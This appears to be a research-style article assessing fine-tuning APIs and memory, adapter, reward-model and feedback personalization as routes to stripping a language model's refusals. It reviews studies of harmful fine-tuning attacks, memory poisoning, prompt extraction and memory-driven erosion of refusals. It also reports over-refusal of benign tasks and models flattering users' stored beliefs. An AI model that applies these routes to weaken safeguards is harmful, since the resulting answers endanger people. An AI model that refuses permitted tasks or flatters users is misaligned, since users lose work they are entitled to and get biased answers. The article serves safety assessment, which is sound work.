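# Personalization and fine-tuning APIs compared as routes to removing a model's safeguards

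## What is being compared

The company that trains and hosts a large language model, called the developer here, usually limits what the model will help with. It trains the model to decline certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, and acts against accounts that break the rules. These measures are the model's safeguards.

Many services also let customers adapt the model, which can weaken its safeguards. A fine-tuning API is a hosted service that trains a customer's copy of a model on a file the customer uploads. A personalization pipeline collects signals from one user, such as messages, ratings and saved notes, and changes the model's behavior for that user without anyone uploading a training file.

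The danger of the fine-tuning route is already known. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) described a training job costing under twenty cents, after which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the free ChatGPT model, would answer a wide range of harmful requests. Two controls address this danger in particular. Data screening checks the training data before or during training, and post-training evaluation tests the changed model for safety before anyone may use it.

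Suppose a service adds a feature that learns from each user's chats. The developer's safety team, an outside assessor, or a regulator has to decide whether that feature needs the same controls as a fine-tuning API. They can't tell from the product's name, because some features sold as personalization retrain part of the model and others leave it unchanged.

### The layers of safeguards

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing its Astra model for release, describes a stack of trained refusals, system-level classifiers (separate models that label text as acceptable or not), and offline detection and disruption of abuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much the same arrangement, with real-time classifiers around the model and warnings or termination for accounts that keep breaking the rules.

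Only the trained refusals are stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. These refusals are learned tendencies, not a separate list of forbidden topics that a developer could lock, so further training on almost anything can disturb them. Stanford HAI drew a similar conclusion from the GPT-3.5 Turbo result. The retrained model complied with kinds of requests that were not in its training file, which suggests that the training had broadly removed the guardrails rather than taught new bad habits one at a time.

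Classifiers and account enforcement are separate from the model's weights. When a customer retrains a copy of the model, the output filter does not change, provided the developer still runs it on that copy.

Some measures fall in between. When one of its classifiers flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text the model reads before the user's messages. This works only to the extent that the model follows instructions, which depends on its weights. OpenAI has added activation classifiers, which analyze the model's internal numerical state as it runs. These may become less accurate if training changes that state. Neither company's post reports how well these measures work on a model that a customer has retrained.

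Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answer them even without being adapted. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An assessor who finds that an adapted model answers some harmful requests therefore needs to know how many the original model answered.

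### Fine-tuning and its materials

Microsoft's *Fine tuning considerations* defines fine-tuning as training an already trained model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset, which adjusts its weights slightly. The dataset typically contains hundreds to thousands of examples. In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Model optimization*, the customer collects examples, uploads them as a file, chooses a training method, starts the job and evaluates the resulting model.

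The examples come mainly in two forms. A demonstration is a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. Training on demonstrations makes those answers, and answers like them, more likely. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, and training adjusts the weights to favor the better one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide to the usual method for preference pairs, recommends that method for subjective matters where people favor one response over another. Ordinary use of a chat service produces both forms. A user who picks the better of two drafts creates a preference pair, and a request for an email, stored with the version the user finally sent, is a demonstration.

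Training need not overwrite the original weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the service trains in their place and adds on top. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calls the leading method of this kind, each original weight matrix W gives way to

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant that sets how strongly they count. Training changes B and A and leaves W alone. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two together hold 65,536, or one number for every 256 in W. Because W stays as it was, one server can keep a single copy of the model and serve many customers from it, each with a different adapter.

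### Personalization pipelines

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort the research into methods that act during training, methods that act while the model is answering, and methods that build a model of the user. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) cuts the field differently, into managing a memory of preferences, generating and scoring personalized answers, and learning from feedback. For someone worried about safeguards, the useful division is by what the user's data ends up changing, and that gives four kinds:

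- Stored memory consists of notes about a user that the service keeps between conversations and places in the model's context, the text it reads before answering, while the weights stay unchanged.
- A personal reward model scores candidate answers by one user's predicted preference, and *LoRe* (2025) is an example that adapts to a new user from very little data.
- A per-user adapter is a small set of extra weights that the service trains on one user's data and loads when it serves that user.
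- Feedback training pools ratings and choices from many users and trains the one model that everyone shares.

Per-user adapters make it hard to separate personalization cleanly from fine-tuning. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. One trains 4.19 million parameters separately for each user on a history of inputs and matching outputs, which are in effect demonstrations. This is technically fine-tuning, even though the user never submitted a fine-tuning job. The paper's proposed design fits only eight numbers to each user and keeps everything else fixed. Whether eight numbers are enough to shift a model's refusals is an open question, since the paper's six test tasks cover classification, rating prediction and text generation, and none of them measures safety.

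Stored memory is at the other extreme, because it is only text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that change a model's parameters and explicitly excludes those that use prompts, examples in the context or retrieved documents. That boundary is sensible for a survey of fine-tuning, but it means that an assessor cannot simply apply the survey's findings to a memory feature.

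### The threat

The concern is a user who deliberately shapes their own data to get answers the model would otherwise refuse. This user has an ordinary account, cannot read or edit the weights, and sees only the model's outputs.

In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access. Some can slip samples into somebody else's training data, some can edit weights directly, some publish a doctored adapter for others to download, and some can only upload data to a hosted fine-tuning service and watch the output. A hostile fine-tuning customer is in the last group. A hostile user of a personalization pipeline generally has less access, since the developer decides which signals to collect and when and how to act on them. This user wants to cause a form of what the survey calls safety alignment drift, a significant departure from the model's original safety policy that needs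 no hidden trigger phrase.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Stanford HAI reported that training on popular, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, found a similar effect when they gave assistants truthful, innocuous memories of everyday life, such as hobbies, work and plans. The assistants answered more harmful requests than the same models did without memory. These experiments involved no attacker, but they bear on deliberate attacks because a user could plant such memories on purpose. The accidental effect is therefore a rough lower bound on what a determined user of the same system could achieve. Guo and colleagues did not test how much further such a user could get.

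Tampering by a third party is a different problem, and defenses against it transfer badly. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) study an outsider who plants a sentence in a document, which the user's assistant then reads and may store as the user's own preference. Their system is designed to distinguish real changes in the user's preferences from planted ones. Poisoning succeeded in 11.5% of attempts against it, compared with 20.0% against a filter that checks only where a statement came from. An attacker who had the system's weights and adapted to it raised the success rate to 24.7%.

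Authenticity checks don't help when the user is the adversary, because the user did write the preference and even a perfect check would pass it. A simpler part of Hossain and colleagues' design still applies. Their system drafts several answers, and a separate classifier with no access to the memory scores each one for risk. The system discards any answer that scores above a fixed limit, which nothing in the stored memory can change, whoever wrote it.

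### What a harmful-answer rate measures

Most of the evidence on both routes is reported as a harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, even when the safeguards erode by accident.

The measured rate of harmful responses depends on what counts as answering. The automatic judge that Guo and colleagues used marks a response as harmful only if it accepts the premise of the request, follows the instruction and gives details that someone could act on. Counting every response except refusals would give a higher rate for the same transcripts. The rate also depends on which requests are tested, so a rate of 30% in one paper and 20% in another may not show which system is safer.

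Relative increases need particular care. Guo and colleagues report that memory raised the rate by between 15.8% and 243.7%. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest increase, from 23.13% to 26.79% with one memory system, which is under four percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest, from 9.00% to 30.93% with another system, which is about 22 points. Part of DeepSeek's large relative increase comes from its low starting rate, and the two models' final rates were within about four points of each other.

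Even a well-measured rate is some distance from harm. For a harmful answer to do its work, the model has to give it, the content has to be correct and specific enough to help, and the answer has to get past any output filter. Roughly,

P(useful harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model answers) × P(answer is useful, if given) × P(filter passes it, if useful)

In an invented example, a model answers 30% of harmful requests, half of those answers are useful, and a filter misses one in ten of the useful answers. The user then gets a useful harmful answer to 1.5% of requests, compared with 15% without the filter. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty of them with the filter in place would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. However, account-level monitoring is designed to notice fifty flagged requests from one account.

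Hossain and colleagues offer some evidence that an assistant's behavior can be altered without making its output harmful. They report that even when poisoning succeeded in memory, it produced no harmful output in most test episodes, which they attribute to the fixed risk limit. Their comparison systems provide similar evidence. An assistant that favored the most recent statement in its memory accepted planted claims in 51.6% of attempts. On a separate set of episodes, where a user's wishes conflicted with a safety rule, it gave harmful answers 13.5% of the time, against 9.8% for a model with no personalization. Because the 51.6% and 13.5% figures come from different episodes, they only suggest that a user's memory is much easier to steer on matters of taste than on matters of safety.

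### Five comparisons

Which route is easier on a given service depends on how much refusal behavior each has been shown to remove, and on how much data and money that takes. Access matters too, including what kind of account each route requires, whether anyone checks the user's identity, and which models are available. The answer also depends on whether the service moderates the user's data before it is used to change the model, whether it moderates the changed model's answers before the user sees them, and what the developer can see and undo afterwards.

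The route that removes more refusals is not always the greater concern in practice. Fine-tuning might remove far more refusals than any set of stored notes but still be the smaller concern if the service offers it only to businesses it has vetted. A memory feature that loosens refusals slightly might matter more if every free account has it and it runs on the developer's most capable model. A strong output filter on both routes could make the difference in refusals nearly irrelevant, but that difference would be decisive if the service dropped the filter for fine-tuning customers. Access alone can overturn a ranking based on refusals. For example, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so newcomers can't use that route, however cheap and effective it may be for existing users.

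## What each kind of personalization lets a user change

Assessing a personalized service starts with finding out which of the four kinds it uses. Even a help page can be misleading about this. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, which covers settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, uses the word "fine-tune" for adjusting them, but the user only picks from a menu, and OpenAI describes no training.

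For each kind of personalization, it is useful to ask what the user supplies, what the service computes from it, which part of the system changes as a result and which part stays the same. An assessor can usually answer the first question by trying the product, but may need the developer to answer the others.

### Stored memory

A memory feature writes notes about the user, stores them, retrieves the ones that seem relevant and inserts them into the model's context. The user has some influence over every step, but by far the most over the writing of the notes.

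ChatGPT writes its notes in two ways. When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, the model wrote a note during the conversation, typically because the user had asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes a memory from past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026. The older method lets a user more or less dictate the note. With the newer one, a model writes the summary from the user's conversations, so the user can't be sure of getting a particular sentence into memory. Users can still ask for a specific note, though, and they can type corrections into the summary where OpenAI shows it to them.

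Some of these notes are instructions. OpenAI counts three things as preferences: a direction about how to respond, a personal constraint such as a vegetarian diet, and a fact that implies a preference, such as where the user lives. It evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries context forward, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. These goals are sensible for a product, but a hostile user also wants the model to follow stored preferences, and none of the goals covers recognizing preferences it should ignore.

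Anthropic changed Claude's memory in August 2026. Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours. It now saves individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so a remark in one chat can affect the next. Users can tell Claude what to remember here too, but it does not store government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates the company's usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

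Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users can tell Gemini what to remember, either on a settings page or in a chat. Another setting, which Google says is on by default, lets Gemini use details and preferences from past chats. Users can also choose to connect other Google apps.

The services differ in how much of the stored material a user can see. Claude keeps short files, one per topic, and the user can open and rewrite any of them. ChatGPT shows less of what it uses. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources, including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and states that the visible summary does not include everything. An assessor who reads only that summary may miss text that affects the answers.

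Retrieval determines which of this material the model gets for a given request. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history when the context is likely to help, not for every response. Claude can search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The user sees each search as a tool call in the conversation. Android Authority (2026) reported that Gemini brings up only the most relevant personal information when needed.

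How the notes enter the context is less well documented. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that relevant information from past conversations may be added to new ones, and compares this to custom instructions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says more specifically that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of notes to the context at the start of each conversation. It infers this from extracted prompts, which are hidden instructions that people have coaxed a model into repeating. Similarly, the programmer Simon Willison asked an earlier version of Claude to list its tools to work out how it searched past chats. The list included one tool for searching conversations and another for fetching recent ones.

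Evidence of this sort can be unreliable, because a model can repeat its prompt incompletely or make parts of it up. It can also go out of date, because developers change these systems often. For example, *PersistBench* describes Claude as extracting notes at the end of a session, which no longer fits the version that Anthropic introduced in August.

On the simplest version of the inferred design, the model receives

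prompt = [M ‖ q]

where M is the user's notes, q is the new request, and the bars mean that the service joins the two pieces of text. The weights that turn this prompt into an answer are the same for every user. A memory feature therefore gives a user roughly the power of someone who pastes the same text at the top of every conversation.

Saving notes in memory is only roughly equivalent to pasting them into a message. Memory saves the user the pasting, which matters little to someone with a single harmful request. More importantly, if the inference from extracted prompts is right, the notes appear in the system prompt near the developer's instructions, where a model may give them more weight than it would in a user's message. However, a summarizing model may soften or drop the text before it reaches the system prompt. An assessor can test for a difference by placing the same notes first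 in memory and then in an ordinary message, and comparing the rates of harmful answers.

Notes can affect answers that they should not. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of four to sixteen notes, each followed by a request. When notes from one area of life were irrelevant to the request, they distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. When the request called for a neutral answer and the notes recorded the user's beliefs, the median model's answer favored those beliefs in 97% of cases. These rates are much higher than ordinary conversation would produce, because the researchers searched for combinations that caused failures and kept only those. The rates also measure relevance and flattery rather than refusal, and a model that readily flatters users may still firmly refuse harmful requests.

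Tone and style settings belong with stored memory because both carry over between conversations and OpenAI describes no change to the weights. ChatGPT has a default personality and six others, from Professional to Cynical. OpenAI says that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. This describes what the setting is meant to do, and OpenAI reports no test results alongside it. With only seven personalities, a developer could run its full set of safety tests on each one. It could not test every possible custom instruction, because users write those in their own words. OpenAI says a saved memory can override a personality's style, so testing the personalities alone would not show how they interact with saved memories.

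In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, the service may create new memories from the old chats. Anthropic lets users either pause Claude's memory, which keeps the notes, or reset it, which deletes them permanently. An assessor can also use a complete reset to check whether personalization changes only stored text. If it does, the account should behave like a new one on the same version of the model after the reset. If the account reliably behaves differently over many test requests, the service has probably changed something besides text.

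### Per-user adapters

A per-user adapter changes the calculation that produces the answer. The user supplies a history, usually inputs paired with outputs, and the service uses it to train a LoRA update BA for each adapted weight matrix W. W itself stays the same for all users.

At rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A), the update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the number in W. A service adapts many matrices at once. The private adapters that Sui and colleagues tested modify two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, an open Meta model with about seven billion weights. Updating those 64 matrices takes 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 weights, which accounts for their figure of 4.19 million per user and is about 0.06% of the number in the model.

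These small percentages are not reassuring. The rank limits how many independent directions an adapter can push a layer's output in, here eight out of 4,096, but not how hard it can push. If refusing depends mainly on a handful of directions, eight may be enough to stop the model from refusing.

How much a user can change depends largely on who writes the outputs in the training history. If the history consists of the user's requests and the model's own replies, training on it mostly teaches the model to answer as it already does, refusals included. If it consists of drafts the user has rewritten, or of the user's own documents, the user writes the answers that the adapter learns to give and is in nearly the same position as a fine-tuning customer. A service that trains only on replies the user has rated highly falls in between, because the user can select replies but not write them.

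Researchers have their own reasons to hold adapters back, as a training job with only a few examples tends to fit accidents of the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, start each user from an adapter prepared on other data and penalize movement away from it. The strength of the penalty is

λ = (1/K) × (1 + αH)

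where K is the number of examples from the user, H is the model's average uncertainty on them, between 0 and 1, and α is a constant. At equal uncertainty, someone with 40 examples faces a tenth of the penalty that someone with four does.

The penalty is a good way to limit accidental drift. It would be much less effective against deliberate steering, because the content of the examples affects its strength only through the model's uncertainty, and it weakens as the user supplies more examples. Wang and colleagues also put a readable summary of the user's preferences in the prompt, so their system combines stored memory with an adapter. An assessor who finds one kind of personalization in a service should check for others.

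### Adapters built from shared parts

Sui and colleagues took adapters trained separately for individual users on four tasks, found the directions that one group's adapters shared, and measured how much of other users' adapters those directions accounted for. Thirty-two shared directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for between 54.1% and 67.9% of the other users' updates, measured by squared size, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

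Part of this overlap comes from the task. When the researchers pooled everyone's examples and divided them at random among artificial users, the resulting adapters also overlapped considerably with the real ones. Directions learned from real users captured 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more than those learned from artificial users, so people share something beyond the task, though less than the headline figures suggest.

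The proposed system, LINEUP, puts most of the adaptation into 32 shared components, each a small update of rank 4. It uses the user's history to narrow these down to a set of candidates, then uses the current request to choose and weight four of them. Eight numbers fitted to the user control a correction to the model's internal state, while the shared components stay fixed. On one classification task, LINEUP was 64.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 47.0% for a model trained on the task without personalization.

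A LINEUP user controls more than eight numbers, because the user's history also selects among shared components. Most of the personalization comes from this selection. Accuracy on that task fell only to 63.4% without the eight-number correction, but it fell to 49.7% when the researchers also replaced the history-based choice of candidates with a random one. The resulting update isn't especially small either, since four components of rank 4 can produce an update of rank 16, twice the rank that the private adapters' size implies.

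A user with a private adapter can move the weights in any direction that the training data supports, up to the limit set by the rank. A LINEUP user can only recombine shared components that the developer learned from other people and then froze, so the user cannot add a new direction. If no combination of these components weakens refusals, no history can do so through this mechanism, however carefully the user constructs it.

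Sui and colleagues did not test whether any combination of components removes the model's safeguards. They suggest that separating the shared components from each user's numbers makes auditing easier, which seems right. There are 35,960 ways to choose four components out of 32, and although their strengths vary continuously, a developer could search this space for weak points before any user arrives. With private adapters, the developer has no comparable list to check in advance. However, a weakness in a shared component is available to every user whose history selects that component.

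### Personal reward models

A personal reward model selects among the base model's answers without changing the base model itself. The user supplies ratings or choices, and the service fits a scoring function to them. For each new request, the base model writes several candidate answers, and the service shows the user the one with the highest score. A determined user could probably train the scoring function to rank every refusal last, but the service could still only select from the answers the base model had produced.

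Let p be the probability that the base model complies with a particular harmful request on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n candidates complies is

P(at least one complies) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model complies 1% of the time (p = 1%) and the scorer chooses among 16 answers (n = 16), the chance that at least one answer complies is about 15%. With p = 0.1% it is about 1.6%, and if the model never complies, the scorer has no complying answer to choose. These are upper limits, because the scorer also has to give the complying answer the highest score. The user could reach the same 15% without personalization by sending the request sixteen times.

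The formula applies to one request at a time, so using an average harmful-answer rate overestimates the result when the model complies with some requests more often than others. For example, if a model complies 10% of the time with one in ten harmful requests and never with the rest, its average rate is 1%. With sixteen candidates per request, at least one will comply for about 81% of the vulnerable requests and none of the others, or about 8% of all harmful requests. If the 1% average instead came from one request in a hundred that the model always answers, re-ranking would add nothing.

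The ceiling also holds only if the service scores complete answers from an unchanged model. Some methods combine preferences with the model's predictions while it is writing. Small changes at each word can add up to an answer that the base model would almost never have written in full, and then the formula no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the developer uses the personal scores to train an adapter, because training changes what the model tends to produce. An assessor therefore needs to know how a service with a personal reward model uses the scores.

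### Feedback into the shared model

Feedback training changes the weights that everyone uses. The user supplies ratings, choices between drafts or conversations, and the developer decides what to include in the next training round. OpenAI says it may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces. A note in a personal account's memory can therefore affect that user's conversations immediately and, if OpenAI selects it for training, other users' conversations later.

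Pooling dilutes each user's contribution. If training weights every example equally, a user who supplies 100 of ten million ratings accounts for 0.001% of the training signal. The dilution is weaker for rare kinds of request. If only 200 of the ten million ratings concerned one such kind, a user who supplied half of those would have considerable influence over how the model learned to treat it.

The pressure can also come from many users at once. Many people find refusals annoying and may rate them poorly without meaning to attack the service. If the developer trained on those ratings without correcting for this, the model could become more compliant for everyone. The size of the effect would depend on what else the developer trains on, which OpenAI's description of the setting doesn't cover.

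Giving feedback that the developer may use for training is a poor route for a user who wants the model to answer a harmful request. The user cannot tell whether the developer used the feedback and has to wait for a new version of the model. Any resulting change also affects everyone else who uses that version, including people who have opted out of personalization by turning memory off, because they all share the same weights.

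The contribution is also hard to take back. OpenAI says it may keep de-identified chat records after a user deletes their account, unless the user had opted out of having their content used to improve its services. Deleting the original chats would not undo past training. The developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model or train again.

### Which kinds run in products

Stored memory is widely used. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have it, and Anthropic turns it on by default even for free accounts. Feedback training also happens in practice, at least to the extent that OpenAI reserves the right to train on personal accounts. By contrast, the evidence for per-user adapters and personal reward models comes from benchmark tests in research papers, such as *LoRe* and those by Sui, Wang and their colleagues.

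OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on memory do not mention weights trained for one person. This is weak evidence about what happens inside the services, because help pages exist to explain settings. It is not settled whether any consumer product in 2026 trains weights for each user. Storage alone would hardly prevent it, since a private adapter of the size that Sui and colleagues tested takes up about 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A regulator should ask the developer directly for a written answer.

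| Kind | What changes | Who is affected | What resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory, including style settings | Text in the model's context; the weights stay fixed | The user | Deleting the notes and every source that could recreate them, and restoring default settings |
| Per-user adapter | Extra weights that the service loads for one user; the original weights stay fixed | The user; with shared components, a flaw can affect others too | Deleting the adapter, and the history if the service would retrain on it |
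| Personal reward model, used for re-ranking | The choice among candidate answers; the answering model stays fixed | The user | Deleting the scorer and the ratings behind it |
| Feedback into the shared model | The weights that everyone uses | Every user of the new version | The developer restoring an earlier version or training again |

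## How much refusal behavior each route has been shown to remove

Researchers have directly measured the loss of refusals for fine-tuning and stored memory. For per-user adapters, personal reward models and feedback training, the evidence comes from related experiments that measured something else. Fine-tuning has produced the highest rates of harmful answers, but in deliberate attacks, whereas the memory figures mostly come from ordinary use.

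### Fine-tuning

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made this danger widely known with a study published in October 2023, which Stanford HAI summarized in January 2024. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its public API, and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, whose weights anyone could download.

Training on ten explicitly harmful examples, at a cost of about $0.20 on OpenAI's service, was enough to make both models respond to most harmful prompts. Training on 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful also produced models that answered a broad range of harmful requests.

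The brief describes these results in words such as "most" and gives no harmful-answer rates, so they can't be compared numerically with the results for other routes. It is good evidence that fine-tuning could remove a large share of a model's refusals in 2023, but both models are long out of date.

Commercial fine-tuning services that moderate their customers' data have remained vulnerable since then. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful-answer rates of 57% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid a $2,000 bug bounty for the finding and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability, so there is little doubt it was real. Either company may have changed its service afterwards, so the same attack might do better or worse today.

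In experiments on open models, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that a very small amount of harmful training signal destabilized refusals on all three sets of harmful requests tested. This suggests a general change in the model rather than a weakness on one list of prompts. The paper also proposes a training method meant to preserve the internal structure associated with refusing, which kept the harmful-answer rate on Google's Gemma-2-9B below 3%. On a hosted service, the developer rather than the customer chooses the training method, so how much refusal behavior fine-tuning removes depends partly on that choice.

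Li and colleagues found in their survey's own experiments that even entirely benign training samples could compromise the safety of models already trained to follow instructions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work with the same result, including a study in which training a model to reason at greater length increased its safety and privacy risks.

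Li and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on modern open ones. Customers of a fine-tuning API can't edit weights directly, but the result suggests that an attack that worked on a 2023 model may not work as well on its successors.

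### Stored memory

The most direct evidence for memory comes from PS-Bench, Guo and colleagues' test. They loaded long histories of harmless conversations from ten simulated users into five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) and ran each system with five models. For every harmful request, the system retrieved three memories and gave them to the model along with the request.

The researchers then sent the same requests to the same models without any memories. Both runs used the same prompt template, so the difference in harmful answers is a fair estimate of the memories' effect. The set contains 750 requests in eight categories, and the averages below weight each category equally.

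| Model | Harmful-answer rate without memory | Rate with memory, lowest to highest of the five systems | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% | 10.0 to 14.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% | 8.1 to 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% | 5.3 to 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% | 12.4 to 21.9 |

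The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The paper's relative figures obscure how large these increases were and can reverse their order. Qwen3-8B's largest relative increase was 157.6%, compared with 102.3% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's rate rose by more percentage points (14.8 against 13.6) because it started higher.

The results behind these averages differ widely by category. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of self-harm requests without memory and 20.4% to 39.8% with it. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 52% of requests in the abuse category without memory, and that rate fell slightly with four of the five memory systems.

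The smallest increases are somewhat uncertain. The rates without memory appear to come from a single pass through the 750 requests, which would give GPT-4o-mini's baseline a standard error of about 1.4 points. An appendix table also lists that baseline as 19.0% instead of 23.1%, which would roughly double the smallest increase. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of the 160 responses they checked, but its errors could still affect a difference of four points if they mostly went in the same direction. These problems are too small to cast doubt on the larger increases.

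Guo and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the design of the memory systems. Mem0, which stores relatively abstract memories, produced the smallest increase on four of the five models, while systems that store detailed episodes generally produced larger increases. The exception was GPT-4o, which had its smallest increase with A-Mem, one of the detailed systems.

### Why harmless memories weaken refusals

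To find out which memories mattered, Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, depression or illness, to some users' histories. Harmful answers increased mainly in the request categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell in the others. The researchers attribute this to the model treating a request as legitimate when a matching memory supplies an innocent reason for it.

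They also examined Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests. These lay close to those of known malicious requests when the model had no memories, but moved toward those of harmless requests when memories were added. This is consistent with the idea that memory changes how the model interprets a request while leaving its tendency to refuse recognizably harmful requests largely intact. If fine-tuning weakens that tendency itself, that could explain why its effects spread to subjects outside the training data while a memory's effects stay close to its theme. The internal evidence comes from one small model, though, so this account is plausible but not established.

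The paper argues that the rate depends on how well the memories match the request rather than on the amount of memory, but its appendix shows that the amount matters too. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 25.1% with one retrieved memory per request to 31.2% with ten under LDAgent, and from 26.4% to 31.9% under MemOS. Both findings can be true if retrieving more memories makes it more likely that one fits the request. Adding a written profile of the user to the usual three memories raised the two rates to 33.6% and 35.4%, higher than any average in the table.

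Guo and colleagues also wrote 1,986 requests, each tailored to the history of the user who would send it. Without memory, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave harmful answers to 11.4% of these, about the same rate as for the ordinary requests. With memory, the average over three systems was 25.4%, about three percentage points above their average on the ordinary requests. The results varied greatly by user. GPT-4o-mini's average rate did not change for a user whose conversations were mostly about daily routine.

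This is the closest PS-Bench comes to deliberate misuse. The researchers tailored the requests to the users but did not write memories designed to weaken refusals. They also judged each request on its own, so the experiments don't show what happens over a long exchange, or after the system stores one of its own harmful answers as a new memory.

### Evidence that context can strengthen refusals

Personal information about the user can make a model less permissive. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job rather than just answering a question. Each model received either no information about the user, a short biography, or a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. Most models refused harmful tasks more often when they had this information.

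They also refused more harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the benign tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% when the biography included the disclosure. The added caution did not reliably persist when the researchers used prompts designed to get around refusals.

The two papers differ in their tasks, models and personal information, so each result could be right for its own setting. In PS-Bench, a history of depression could make a related request seem more understandable. In the agentic tests, a disclosed condition may have made the model more cautious about acting for someone vulnerable. An assessor can't assume the direction or size of the effect before testing the particular service.

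*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models told to adopt a persona were initially more likely to follow harmful requests and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like models without a persona. A test limited to the first message would therefore overstate the persona's effect on a long conversation. The effect of a stored style instruction may fade similarly, although a memory feature supplies the instruction again in each new conversation.

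### What PersistBench adds

PersistBench, the benchmark from Pulipaka and colleagues, covers more recent models but does not test whether they refuse harmful requests. Of its 500 samples, 200 test whether irrelevant memories distort an answer, 200 test whether the model flatters the user's stored beliefs, and 100 test whether it uses memory when it should.

The researchers generated three answers to each sample in the first two groups and counted the sample as a failure if any of the three failed. The median failure rate of 53% for irrelevant memories could therefore mean that anywhere from about 18% to 53% of individual answers were faulty, depending on how often a model that failed once on a sample failed on it again.

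Models differed much more on irrelevant memories than on flattery. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the samples with irrelevant memories, while a version of Qwen3-235B-A22B set to reason before answering failed 91%. GPT-5.2 again did best on flattery, but failed 59% of the samples. When the researchers swapped memories at random between samples, failures from irrelevant memories fell by a factor of two to twelve, so many of those failures depended on the particular combination of memory and request. Guo and colleagues' theme experiment supports the same conclusion.

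Handling memory well on PersistBench doesn't guarantee firm refusals. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the samples with irrelevant memories, while the standard Qwen3-235B-A22B failed 76%. But on PS-Bench, GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate rose slightly more than Qwen's. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that results on one benchmark can't replace results on the other.

### Training on one person's data

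No published experiment appears to have trained an adapter on one user's history and then measured refusals. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) has a similar setup, adapting small models to collections of text from individual people, but its discussion of side effects concerns general ability. Earlier work that it cites found that low-rank updates disturb a model's existing behavior less than full fine-tuning does, but that continued training on a narrow collection of text can damage general ability, including instruction following. Refusals are also learned behavior, so they might deteriorate in the same way.

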